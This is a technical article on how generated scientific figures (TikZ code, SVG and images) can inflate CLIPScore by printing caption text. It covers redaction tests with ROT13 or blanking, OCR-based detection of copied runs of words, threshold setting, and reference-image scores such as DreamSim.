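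Later evidence for reference-image scores is better. In 2026, Greisinger and Eger found a correlation with human ratings of 0.260 for CLIPScore and 0.586 for DreamSim, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But the 2023 study used a different image score from DreamSim, and a higher correlation with human ratings doesn't by itself show that copied text won't inflate a score.

### Simpler figures and familiar styles

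GPT-4's figures were also much simpler than the human-made ones, which could have lowered their similarity scores without any copying. Belouadi and colleagues measured the length of the code in tokens and ran another round of best-worst scaling, in which one annotator judged complexity and four judged quality. They rescaled these results to run from 0 to 1.

| Source | Tokens of code | Complexity | Quality |
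|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 917 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLiMA-13B | 423 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-13B | 420 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 187 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Claude 2's programs were shorter still, at 179 tokens. A diagram with four boxes can suit its caption perfectly but look nothing like the crowded original. Its similarity to the original would be low, and a thousand such diagrams would give a high KID. The quality ratings fit this reading, since the annotators thought GPT-4's simple figures were about as good as CLiMA's.

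The fine-tuned models also had an advantage on these scores because they were trained on drawings from the same kinds of sources as the test figures, so they had picked up the usual style. As far as anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows, GPT-4 and Claude 2 had no such training, so their lower scores may be partly due to style.

Simplicity and style can explain why GPT-4 trailed on image similarity and KID, but they explain its lead on CLIPScore less convincingly. A plain drawing might fit a caption better than a cluttered one, and GPT-4 may have understood more of the captions because it was a much stronger language model than LLaMA. The long copied runs are the best reason to think that copying also contributed. Comparing the CLIPScores of GPT-4 figures with and without a long copied run would test this more directly. The model and its drawing style would stay the same, although the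 captions in the two groups might still differ.

In this study, CLIPScore, the image similarity score and KID all used CLIP embeddings, and CLIP responds to written words in both images of a pair. A figure full of copied text may therefore score as slightly more similar to a human-made figure with many labels. The disagreement in the table could then understate the difference between the drawings.

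### False alarms and misses in later tables

The same pattern appeared in 2025, when Belouadi and colleagues compared two newer systems that had overtaken CLiMA. AutomaTikZ-v2 is a language model that takes the caption as text input. TikZero predicts an image embedding from the caption and generates code from that embedding, so the part that generates the code never receives the caption's words. TikZero+ is a version in which it does. Thirteen annotators took part in a new round of best-worst scaling on 100 items.

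| System | CLIPScore | DreamSim | KID × 100 (lower is better) | Human caption similarity | Human image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomaTikZ-v2 | 15.8 | 50.5 | 3.5 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 52.8 | 5.1 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 56.3 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 56.5 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

AutomaTikZ-v2 beats TikZero on CLIPScore and loses to it on DreamSim, which is the warning sign from 2023. This time AutomaTikZ-v2 does better on KID, so the reference-based scores don't always agree with each other. More importantly, annotators on average also rated AutomaTikZ-v2's figures as slightly closer to the captions and less similar to the human-made figures. Their ranking for caption similarity matched CLIPScore's for all four systems. A model can fit captions better without copying them, even if its figures look less like the human-made ones. However,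 the gap between the two systems was smaller in the annotators' ratings than in CLIPScore, and a redaction test later in the same study pointed to copied text as the main reason for the gap.

Human ratings can also diverge for reasons other than copying. In the 2026 study by Greisinger and Eger, annotators gave GPT-5 an average of 4.18 out of 5 for following the description but only 3.48 for matching the human-made figure. A small model that the researchers trained scored almost the same for matching, at 3.46. Greisinger and Eger suggest that the machine-written descriptions may have left out details of the figures, or that people judge more strictly when they have an image to compare with.

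The check can also miss copying. In the automatic scores from 2026, fifteen systems come in the same order on CLIPScore and DreamSim, apart from one. This agreement doesn't rule out copying, because both scores also tend to rise with the share of programs that compiled, as they would if every failed program counted as zero. A model that often fails would then score low on both, even if its finished figures were full of copied text. The comparison works best when, as in 2023, every system has an image for every caption.

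GPT-4o is a more troubling case because its results in the 2025 table would not raise suspicion. It has the highest CLIPScore and DreamSim score, and people preferred its figures on both questions. But after the redaction test, Belouadi and colleagues suspected that copied captions had inflated its CLIPScore. A model that draws well enough can lead on all of these measures even if it also copies captions.

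## Measuring how much of a score comes from copied text

An evaluator can measure how much of a score depends on the text in a figure by making that text unreadable and computing the score again. Belouadi and colleagues did this in 2025 for eleven systems, including GPT-4o. This redaction test leaves the drawing unchanged, so any change in the score has to come from the text. A comparison between models can't isolate the effect of the text, because the models also differ in skill and style.

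### The procedure

For a figure written as code, the test has five steps:

1. Find every string that the program prints visibly.
2. Replace each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z.
3. Render the altered code.
4. Compute CLIPScore against the original caption.
5. Divide the new score by the old one.

The substitution in step 2 is the ROT13 cipher, which turns "Input layer" into "Vachg ynlre". Spaces, capitalization and punctuation don't change, so the label stays in the same place at about the same size, but its spelling no longer matches the caption. Digits don't change either, so a caption full of numbers would still partly match the altered text. The formula x² + 2xy + y² becomes k² + 2kl + l², which still looks like the same kind of formula.

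Step 1 needs the most care because only the visible text should change. ROT13 would turn the TikZ command `\node` into `\abqr`, and the program would no longer compile. Colour names, drawing options and commands such as `\alpha` also have to stay as they are. A label assembled by a loop may not appear in the code as a complete string. Small text matters too, because Lin and colleagues found that it could dominate a CLIP score in web images, and that larger text usually did not raise the score further. Belouadi and colleagues scrambled all visible strings but don't explain how they located them, so another team could get slightly different numbers.

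The published ratios are ratios of averages:

$$\text{redaction ratio} = \frac{\text{average score after redaction}}{\text{average score before redaction}}$$

Suppose one figure's score falls from 40 to 8 and another's stays at 4. The ratio of the averages is 6/22, or 27%, while the average of the two separate ratios is 60%. The published method uses the ratio of the averages, which gives more weight to high-scoring figures. This makes sense because those figures contribute most to a model's average. But the ratio doesn't show whether every figure lost a little or a few lost nearly everything. An evaluator looking for copied captions should also sort the figures by points lost and open those at the top.

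### What happened to the scores

The table includes several versions of TikZero, but only some of them pass the caption's text to the part that writes the code. Qwen2.5 Coder is a language model for programming, and IDEFICS 3 is a small general-purpose chatbot.

| System | Code writer sees the caption's words | CLIPScore | After redaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
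| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | Yes | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | Yes | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ-v2 | Yes | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned with captions as text | Yes | 15.7 | 8.7 | 55.6% |
| IDEFICS 3 (8B) | Yes | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned | No | 10.7 | 6.5 | 60.9% |
| TikZero, trained with squared error | No | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero | No | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
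| AutomaTikZ (CLiMA-13B) | Yes | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| AutomaTikZ-v2, failed version | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Human-made figures | – | – | – | 50.8% |

AutomaTikZ-v2 led TikZero by 5.7 points before redaction and by 0.8 afterwards, so about 86% of the lead depended on readable text. Against the TikZero trained with squared error, it went from 5.2 points ahead to 0.2 behind. Belouadi and colleagues concluded that AutomaTikZ-v2 had scored higher mainly because it matched strings, not because it drew better. They put it more strongly in their conference slides, writing that models of this kind "prioritize copying strings over better visuals".

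The results don't fully support that claim. AutomaTikZ-v2 kept 50.8% of its score, the same share as the human-made figures, so by this measure its score depended on text no more than theirs did. TikZero is the exception. The part that writes its code never sees the caption's words, so many of its labels may be missing or wrong, in which case redacting them would barely lower its score. The 5.7 points could therefore reflect TikZero's poor labels as much as AutomaTikZ-v2's copying. The result does show that, without readable words, AutomaTikZ-v2's figures match their captions hardly any better than TikZero's.

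IDEFICS 3 is a more suspicious case. Its CLIPScore was 4.3 points above TikZero's before redaction and 2.4 points below it afterwards, and its ratio is far below the human one. Its DreamSim score was also low, at 45.5 compared with TikZero's 52.8. An evaluator using only the original CLIPScores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, at least for their drawings.

### Giving the same model the caption's words

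The fine-tuned versions of TikZero come close to a controlled experiment on how a model uses the caption's words. Belouadi and colleagues fine-tuned TikZero for one pass over a set of captioned TikZ programs, still without showing the caption to the part that writes the code. They then repeated this with the caption as an additional text input. Adding the caption raised CLIPScore by 5.0 points but the redacted score by only 2.2, so more than half of the gain depended on readable text. Similarity to the human-made figures, measured by DreamSim, did not improve (53.2 without the caption and 53.0 with it).

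For TikZero+, the team also reset the code-writing part to its original weights and trained for five passes over the training data. CLIPScore rose by another 8.5 points and the redacted score by 2.7, and DreamSim reached 56.3. The ratio fell from 55.6% to 47.5% even though the drawings had clearly improved, so a falling ratio doesn't mean that a model is getting worse. TikZero+ may have learned to label its figures about as fully as people do.

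### GPT-4o copies, and still comes first

GPT-4o lost 18.5 points, more than any other system, and its ratio of 41.9% is well below the human ratio of 50.8%. Belouadi and colleagues therefore suspected it of copying captions. However, its redacted score of 13.3 is still the highest in the table, and the top three systems stay in the same order.

A rough calculation suggests how large the inflation might be. If GPT-4o's drawings were just as good but its score depended on text only as much as the human-made figures' scores do, its CLIPScore would be about 26 (13.3/0.508). That is between five and six points below the published score but still above the scores of Qwen2.5 Coder and TikZero+. The calculation assumes that good labels add to a score in proportion to the quality of the drawing, which nobody has checked, but it illustrates how a model can have an inflated score and still deserve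 first place.

The prompt may have contributed to the copying. Belouadi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a scientific figure "according to the following requirements", followed by the caption. This prompt lacked the 2023 prompt's instruction to keep the caption out of the picture. Qwen2.5 Coder and IDEFICS 3 received the same prompt but had quite different ratios, so the prompt alone can't explain GPT-4o's result.

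### Comparing the redacted scores with human ratings

If redaction removes an unfair advantage, the redacted scores should agree better with people's judgments of how well figures fit their captions. The same study collected these judgments from one faculty member, eight PhD students and four research scientists, who produced six complete sets of annotations for each question. Their split-half correlation for caption similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.60 in the 2023 study.

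CLIPScore and the human ratings use different scales, so the table below rescales each one, with the lowest of the four rated systems at 0 and the highest at 100.

| System | CLIPScore | CLIPScore after redaction | Human caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikZero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutomaTikZ-v2 | 26 | 13 | 11 |
| TikZero+ | 65 | 70 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For AutomaTikZ-v2, redaction brings the score almost exactly into line with the annotators' rating. (Belouadi and colleagues estimated that the gap between AutomaTikZ-v2 and TikZero was 40% smaller in the annotators' ratings than in CLIPScore, but on this scale it is closer to 60% smaller.) For TikZero+, redaction moves the score slightly further from the human rating. Four systems are too few to show that redacted scores generally predict human judgment better, and the systems rank in the same order in all three columns.

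The annotators ranked GPT-4o first, which is good evidence that its lead didn't come only from copied text. But they saw the original figures, including any copied captions, so the text could have influenced them too. Showing people the redacted figures would test whether it did, though redaction would also make every properly labelled figure look broken.

### Labels that the figure needs

ROT13 scrambles both necessary axis labels and pasted captions. A drawing without any letters has a ratio of 100%, because there is nothing to scramble, while a carefully labelled flow chart could have a very low one. No ratio is good or bad by itself, so the human-made figures are an important baseline. Belouadi and colleagues computed the human ratio on the same test set, so it accounts for how much text people normally include in figures with those captions.

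The human ratio of 50.8% applies only to that test set and encoder. It would probably be higher for a collection of geometric constructions and lower for labelled network diagrams, so a team with different captions needs to compute its own. Even then, a model can match the human ratio because its errors cancel out in the average. For example, it might leave the labels out of half its figures and print the whole caption in some of the others.

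To avoid this, an evaluator could scramble only runs of more than five consecutive caption words, which human authors hardly ever copy into their figures. Ordinary labels would stay readable, and most human-made figures would keep their scores. Any drop in the score would then come from long copied passages. This method would underestimate the effect because it would miss paraphrases and shorter copied phrases.

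### Nonsense words can affect the score too

Scrambled text such as "Vachg ynlre" probably changes a figure's embedding too. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can often match a picture of a random string to the same string as text.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with tests of CLIP on images of words in coloured ink. CLIP treated the invented word "zarp" as a colour name simply because it appeared in the image. In other tests, however, replacing a real colour word with an invented one made CLIP more likely to rely on the ink colour. A meaningless word therefore seems to compete less with the rest of the picture when it doesn't match any of the available answers. This usually applies to ROT13 labels, because the caption rarely contains them.

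Nonsense could still pull the embedding away from the caption and push the score below what the drawing would earn with no text at all. Let *S* be the original score, *R* the score with scrambled text and *B* the score with the text blanked out. Then

$$S - R = (S - B) + (B - R)$$

The first bracket is the number of points the readable text added, and the second is the number the scrambled text took away. Suppose a figure scores 30 with its original text, 16 with blanks and 13 with scrambled letters. Scrambling with ROT13 lowers the score by 17 points, but only 14 came from the original text. The ratio to the original score would be 43% with scrambling and 53% with blanks. Belouadi and colleagues published only the scrambled version, so the second bracket is unknown for their figures.

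If nonsense lowers every system's score, comparing each model with the human ratio removes only part of the problem, because a model that prints more text also ends up with more nonsense. This could partly explain GPT-4o's low ratio.

### Ratios of very low scores

The original AutomaTikZ has a ratio of 75.0%, one of the highest in the table, even though it receives the caption as text. Belouadi and colleagues call it an exception and suggest that its low starting score may be the reason. That score is only 4.0, so a half-point change after redaction would move the ratio by 13 percentage points, compared with less than two for GPT-4o. AutomaTikZ had also copied hardly any long runs of words in 2023, so its high ratio may be partly correct.

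The failed version of AutomaTikZ-v2 shows more clearly how the ratio can mislead. It used TikZero's network without the vision encoder and never properly learned to work from text. Its ratio of 36.6% is lower than GPT-4o's, but its score fell by only half a point, from 0.8 to 0.3, so the low ratio doesn't indicate heavy copying.

Using ratios also assumes that a score of zero means no match. An encoder might give any scientific-looking figure a few points for any scientific caption. AutomaTikZ's score fell from 4 to 3, so it kept 75% of its score, but if that floor were 2 points, it would have kept only 50% of its score above the floor. GPT-4o's share would drop less, from 42% to 38%. An evaluator can estimate the floor by scoring figures against captions that belong to other figures. The failed system's average of 0.8 suggests that the floor was low in this study, but another encoder may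 have a higher one.

A results table should give the original score, the redacted score and the ratio together. The loss in points is often the easiest to interpret. It is 18.5 for GPT-4o, 7.8 for AutomaTikZ-v2, 2.8 for TikZero and 1.0 for the original AutomaTikZ.

### Scrambling, deleting or blanking

Instead of scrambling the strings, an evaluator can delete them or leave blank spaces in their place. Each choice changes something different.

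| Change | What stays the same | What the drop in score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble all letters | Layout and the look of a labelled figure | Readable spelling, plus any effect of nonsense | Nonsense isn't neutral |
| Delete all strings | Shapes, but not always their size or position | The presence of text, plus any change in layout | Boxes shrink when their labels disappear |
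| Leave blanks of the same size | Shapes and layout | The presence of text | Empty boxes may look odd to the encoder |
| Scramble only long runs from the caption | Ordinary labels | Long copied passages | Misses short pieces and paraphrases |

Deleting the text is the simplest change, but many TikZ shapes resize to fit their text, so removing a label can turn a wide box into a small square and move the arrows attached to it. LaTeX's `\phantom` command prints nothing but reserves the space its contents would have taken up, so the rest of the figure stays in place. Covering the text with a coloured rectangle also preserves the layout, but hides any lines or shading behind the words.

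The evidence that blanking works comes from web images, not figures. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove images from CLIP's training data in which only the printed text matched the caption. They filled each area of text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, recomputed the CLIP score and kept the half of the images with the highest new scores. They sorted 500 images by hand to check the method.

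The filter kept 7% of the images where only the text matched the caption, such as many book covers. It kept 67% of those where the picture matched and there was no text, and 48% of those where both the picture and the text matched. A simpler filter, which dropped any image that shared a short string with its caption, kept 22% of the images where both matched. Computing the score again without the text can often distinguish a labelled picture from a page of words, which counting shared text can't do. This distinction matters for figures because a good drawing and a printed caption may both contain the right words.

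Removing only the words shared with the caption may be enough. In the erasure experiment by Lin and colleagues, erasing the rest of the text as well barely lowered the average score further. A test on figures could also adapt their control for image damage by blanking a few unlabelled shapes about the same size as the text.

### No redaction test yet for the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a redaction test on a model released in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its ratio of 41.9% is little evidence of how much its successors copy. The most recent large comparison of TikZ models, by Greisinger and Eger, includes GPT-5, which came out in 2025. They mention text in figures as a known way to exploit scores such as CLIPScore, but report only unredacted CLIPScores. Their prompts are also long descriptions instead of captions, so a redaction test would need a new human baseline.

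In their 2025 study, Belouadi and colleagues didn't publish redacted scores for two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although both showed the suspicious pattern that first drew attention to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The two versions had CLIPScores of 21.2 and 21.7, more than twice TikZero's, but their DreamSim scores of 47.6 and 44.6 were lower than TikZero's.

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) reports the closest recent measurement for models that generate pixels directly. It masks the text in generated images to test whether the text's meaning has leaked into the rest of the picture. It does not test whether the text has raised a caption score.

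## Finding copied text when only the finished image is available

An evaluator can scramble the text in a figure's code only if the code contains that text. Image generators output pixels, and an SVG program may draw each letter as a curve, so that its code contains coordinates instead of words. In both cases, the evaluator has to recover the text from the picture with OCR, which makes mistakes that searching the code would avoid.

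OCR does have one advantage over searching the code. It only finds visible text, so colour names and drawing options can't cause false matches.

### From an image to a word count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Detect the areas of the image that contain text.
2. Read each area with OCR.
3. Join lines that belong to the same block of text, and keep separate labels apart.
4. Normalise the OCR text and the caption by putting both in lower case, removing punctuation and rejoining words split at the end of a line.
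5. Count how many of the caption's words and runs of words appear in the OCR text.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. If a model prints a caption over four lines and the OCR program returns each line separately, no run can be longer than one line. Joining all the text in the image causes the opposite error, because two unrelated labels can then form a phrase that isn't in the image.

Suppose the caption is "A red circle inside a blue square" and the OCR result is "red circle blue square".

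| Length of run | Runs in the caption | Runs found in the image | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2 words | 6 | 2 ("red circle", "blue square") | 33% |
| 3 words | 5 | 0 | 0% |

These numbers depend on how words are counted. Lin and colleagues compared sets of distinct words in their study of web images. Under that rule, the two uses of "a" count once after normalisation, and the share of single words rises to 4 of 6, or 67%. Sets also discard word order, so they can't show whether the image contains a phrase or scattered words.

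A good drawing that labelled the circle "red circle" and the square "blue square" could produce exactly this table. As with code, a long run such as "circle inside a blue square" is much better evidence of copying, because labels seldom need the caption's connecting words.

The number of consecutive caption words that should raise suspicion depends on the kind of image. Human-made figures in the 2023 TikZ study almost never repeated more than five in a row, but posters and slides may differ. To set the threshold, an evaluator should run the same OCR program on human-made images for the same captions, at the same size. OCR errors then affect both counts, though perhaps not equally, since generated letters are more often malformed.

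### How well OCR reads generated images

OCR programs learn mostly from real documents and photographs, whose letters are usually well formed. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on about 500 images, most of them from image generators. The table shows how much of the correctly formed text each system recovered.

| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 72.0% | 92.1% |
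| GOT-OCR 2.0 | 61.0% | 85.3% |
| MonkeyOCR | 57.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on labelled generated text | 91.8% | 97.2% |

The top three systems in the table are specialised OCR programs. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL are general models, and their scores may be lower because they also had to mark malformed characters in their answers. The improvement from 80.7% to 91.8% suggests that training on generated text helps, though newer models may also read better.

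Unusual lettering is still hard for models to read. On images from one of Google's Gemini generators, a text-reading model trained by Zhu and colleagues recovered 83% of normal text but only 58% of extremely stylised text. It recovered 84% of low-contrast text, about the same as for normal text.

Running a second OCR program is an easy way to check the first. Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, asked image generators to reproduce passages of up to 512 words and read the results with two programs, PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR. For GPT-Image-1.5 at medium quality, the word error rates were 34.7% and 35.1%. At low quality they were 61.3% and 51.1%, so the choice of program mattered more when the text was harder to read. These rates include the generator's own spelling mistakes. Two programs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't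 prove they are right.

### Misread words break long runs

OCR errors are most likely to break up long runs of copied words, which are the best evidence of copying. If a program reads each word correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read a six-word run correctly only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If it reads only 72% of words correctly, it will read the whole run correctly 14% of the time.

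Suppose an image contains the 14-word caption "A cycle of three states, with an arrow from each state to the next", and OCR misreads only the seventh word. Thirteen of the 14 single words still match, or 93%, but only three of the nine six-word runs do, because the other six contain the misread word.

The usual remedy is to allow approximate matches. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a value between 0 and 1. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) accepts a match if this value is below 0.30 when checking whether a scientific figure contains its required labels.

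The same limit can create false matches and miss real ones when applied to single words. "Loss" and "less" differ by one letter in four, a distance of 0.25, so they would match. "From" misread as "frorn" has a distance of 0.40, so it would not match.

Comparing whole runs of words works better. If OCR returns "frorn each stale to the next" for "from each state to the next", the strings differ by three edits. Dividing by the length of the longer string, 28 characters including spaces, gives a distance of about 0.11. Unrelated labels are very unlikely to come that close to a six-word phrase by chance.

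This approach also suits the errors that generators make. In Hong and Zhou's test of GPT-Image-2, the character error rate was 4.9% but the word error rate was 28.3%, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. An exact search would therefore miss many copied phrases that a person would recognise immediately.

### Readers that correct what they see

Many newer OCR systems are vision-language models, which use the surrounding words to help them read. This can help with blurred text, but it can also lead the models to add words that aren't there. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five such models with two traditional OCR systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers changed some of the characters, the output of all five models differed more from the displayed text than that of either traditional system.

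If the model that reads the image completes a half-legible phrase, it could report a long run of caption words that the image doesn't contain. The evaluator should never show this model the caption, because the model could use it to guess illegible words.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) changes about 5% of the characters in a document and prints the result clearly, so the correct transcription is known exactly. An evaluator could adapt this test to figures by printing captions with a few deliberate misspellings and checking whether the reader's transcription keeps them.

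Evaluators can also use TikZ figures to check OCR accuracy with little effort. The code contains the exact text, so they can render the figures, run OCR and count the errors without transcribing anything by hand. The result applies mainly to clean, typeset lettering and probably overstates accuracy on images from pixel generators.

Other writing systems need their own checks. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the evaluator has to count characters or first split the text into words. A run of six Chinese characters is also much shorter than six English words, so the English threshold can't be reused for Chinese.

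OCR usually reads a malformed Chinese character as the intended one, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextVerifier*. In their example, PP-OCRv6 reported a confidence above 0.99 for a clearly wrong character, so high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct transcription. In English, a wrong letter usually changes the word that OCR returns. Missing a malformed character matters less for detecting copying than for judging print quality, because the image model was still copying the caption.

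OCR can also mistake parts of a drawing for letters or digits. It may read a circle as "O", a vertical line as "l" and a row of tick marks as a string of ones. These errors rarely create a long match with a caption, but they can break up a real match.

### Masking the text and scoring again

Counting the caption words that appear in the image shows how much text was copied, but not how much the copying raised the score. To measure that, an evaluator can mask the detected text, fill the area from its surroundings and recompute the score against the original caption. Masking needs only the position of the text, so it still works when OCR finds a word but misreads it.

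*T-MARS*, the 2023 filter for CLIP's training data, used this method and kept the half of the images with the highest masked scores. Maini and colleagues estimated that reading the text, rather than just locating it, would have taken about ten times as much computation.

In their hand-sorted sample of image-caption pairs from LAION, the caption matched only the text printed in the image in about 21% of pairs, and matched both the text and the picture in another 19%.

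With a pool of 64 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image network, training on the data the masking filter kept raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% without further filtering to 32.5%. Removing every image whose text overlapped with the caption gave 29.1%. Masking may have done better because it can keep images whose text and visual content both match the caption. In a smaller controlled experiment, these were as useful as images with no text, while images in which only the text matched did about as much harm as mislabelled ones.

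### What carries over to evaluation

An evaluator can reuse the steps in *T-MARS* of detecting text, masking it and scoring the image again, but not its ranking rule, which always discards the half of the images with the lowest masked scores. *T-MARS* also discarded about a third of the hand-sorted images that matched their captions and contained no text, because their scores were low even without masking. An evaluator who applied the same rule would confuse poor drawings with copied captions.

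The change in score is more informative. When Maini and colleagues masked the text in images, the scores of text-only images fell sharply, while those of images with only visual content hardly changed. An evaluator shouldn't discard images whose scores drop sharply, since removing a model's worst outputs would make the model look better than it is.

The purpose is also different, because a CLIP model meant to recognise objects doesn't need most book covers, but a scientific figure needs its labels. The baseline therefore must come from human-made images with their text masked. The 50.8% that Belouadi and colleagues found can't be the baseline because it came from scrambled letters.

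### Damage from the filling-in

Filling is nearly harmless when a label sits on a plain white background. If the text crosses a curve or lies on a shaded bar, the patch also removes part of the drawing. A false detection can erase a shape that contained no text.

An evaluator can estimate this damage by filling areas of the same size elsewhere in the image, as Lin and colleagues did with web images. If *M* is the score with the text masked and *C* is the score with the other areas filled, then

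$$\text{contribution of the text} = C - M$$

Suppose an image scores 30 originally, 18 with its text masked and 27 with other areas filled. Masking the text lowers the score by 12 points, but filling other areas lowers it by 3, so the text contributed about 9. The comparison is fairest when the filled areas cover about as much of the drawing as the text mask does. Filling empty margins would not damage the drawing, so it would make the text's contribution look too large.

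Some evidence suggests that covering text with a simple patch does little harm. After Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the writing on their sticky notes, OpenAI's CLIP models still named nearly every object. But the notes lay beside the objects, whereas labels in figures often touch the parts they describe.

Text that the detector misses causes the opposite problem. It stays in the image after masking and keeps the score high, so the effect of the text looks smaller than it is. The text-recognition software that Lin and colleagues used struggled with images containing more than 100 separate words, which could be a problem for dense diagrams. Running a different detector on the masked image can reveal some of the remaining text.

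OCR can also find words that the encoder can't read. Many CLIP models shrink images to 224 pixels across, so letters 20 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel image end up about four pixels high. A caption in letters that small still counts as copied, but masking it may barely change the score, so an evaluator should report both the word count and the masked score.

Text size is a poor substitute for either measure. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger notes misled encoders more often, but in web images larger matching text usually didn't produce a higher CLIP score.

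### Setting a threshold by hand

To decide whether an image contains copied text, an evaluator needs a threshold for the word count, such as a longest run of at least six words. The evaluator can set it using only normal examples. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for their detector of malformed characters at a high percentile of the scores for normal characters, such as the 90th. For copying, an evaluator could choose a run length that only 1% of human-made images reach. This limits false alarms on similar images, but it doesn't show how many copies the test misses.

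People have to look at the images to measure how often copied text is missed. In *ReViCo* (2026), people correctly judged whether an image contained wrong characters 94.5% of the time, far more often than the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging copying is a different task, because labellers also have to read the caption and decide whether it called for the words in the image. They shouldn't see the OCR result or the model's name.

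In this invented example, labellers check 200 random images from one model and find 40 copied captions. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a copy, and recall is the share of copies that the test flags.

| Longest run needed | Copies flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 38 | 30 | 56% | 95% |
| 4 words | 36 | 12 | 75% | 90% |
| 6 words | 30 | 2 | 94% | 75% |

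The best threshold depends on its use. Someone who will open every flagged image can choose three words and dismiss the false alarms by eye. For an automatic count, six words may be better, with a correction for the missed copies:

$$\text{estimated copies} = \text{flagged images} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If the test flags 160 of the same model's 1,000 images, the estimate is 160 × 0.9375/0.75, or 200. Choosing the threshold on one half of the labelled sample and measuring its errors on the other half avoids underestimating those errors.

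The test's precision is lower for a model that copies less. Suppose another model copies only 20 captions in 1,000 images. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on clean images, the six-word test would flag 15 copies and about 12 clean images, so its precision would fall from 94% to about 56%. Estimating precision therefore requires a labelled sample from each model.

The sample also has to contain enough copies to estimate recall. By the formula Maini and colleagues used for their own sample, about 400 random images are enough to estimate how common copying is to within five percentage points. But if only 5% of the images contain copies, that sample includes about 20 images with copies, and an estimated recall of 80% would be uncertain by nearly 18 points either way. Labelling extra images with medium or high overlap helps, as long as the evaluator gives them less weight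 when calculating the overall rates.

A good average can hide serious errors in a few images. Hong and Zhou used GPT-4.1 to estimate how much of the text in each image was legible, then labelled 400 images by hand. The averages were close (97.2% for the model and 95.4% for the human labels), and the correlation was 0.785. Removing eight outliers raised the correlation to 0.920, but in those eight images more than 30% of the characters were unreadable, and the model had rated about 95% of the characters as clear. Evaluators should inspect such outliers before removing them, because they may be the cases that the automatic check can't handle.

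## Choosing a score that rewards copying less

An evaluator can replace CLIPScore instead of correcting it with a redaction test. The main alternatives are reference-image scores, measures based on an encoder trained on figures, and models that answer questions about an image or grade it. Copied text can raise the score under each alternative, but under different conditions.

### Comparing the image with a human-made one

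Copied words raise a score that compares the generated image with a reference image only if they make the two look more alike. They usually don't, because human authors draw what the caption describes, while a copied caption is mostly lines of text on a white page.

The protection is weaker when the reference contains many of the caption's words. Suppose a caption lists the six stages of a pipeline and the author drew six labelled boxes. A model that prints the caption reproduces all six labels, which can bring the embeddings of the two images closer together. DreamSim is vulnerable to this because one of its three networks is CLIP. Blanking the text in both images before comparing them would remove the shared words, but scrambling it with ROT13 would leave matching words, because the cipher turns the same word into the same nonsense in each image.

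A reference also shows only one way to draw the caption. An author may have arranged the three states in a ring, while a model puts them in a row with a long arrow back to the start. Both are correct, but the row would lose points. *SVGauge* (Zini, Frigieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a triangle with rounded corners where the reference has sharp ones. Such penalties lower the scores of good drawings and so narrow their lead over images that copy the caption. Vague captions make the problem worse because they allow more valid drawings. If several human-made figures exist for a caption, an evaluator can compare the image with each and keep the highest similarity.

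### How well reference-image scores agree with people

In *DeTikZify* (2024), Belouadi, Ponzetto and Eger introduced a model that turns a finished figure or a hand-drawn sketch into TikZ code. They tested it and OpenAI's GPT-4V in two settings each, making four systems. One group of six experts judged the systems' versions of finished figures, and another judged versions drawn from sketches. For each of 100 originals, the experts picked the most and least similar versions.

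The table shows how four automatic scores correlated with these judgments. LPIPS and DISTS are older measures of how similar two images look. SelfSim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings from DeTikZify's own image encoder, which at that time was an unmodified SigLIP encoder.

| Score | Single figures | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| DreamSim | 0.42 | 0.95 |
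| SelfSim | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The last column covers only four systems, so it is very coarse. The results for single figures are a better guide, and on those DreamSim and SelfSim were about equally good.

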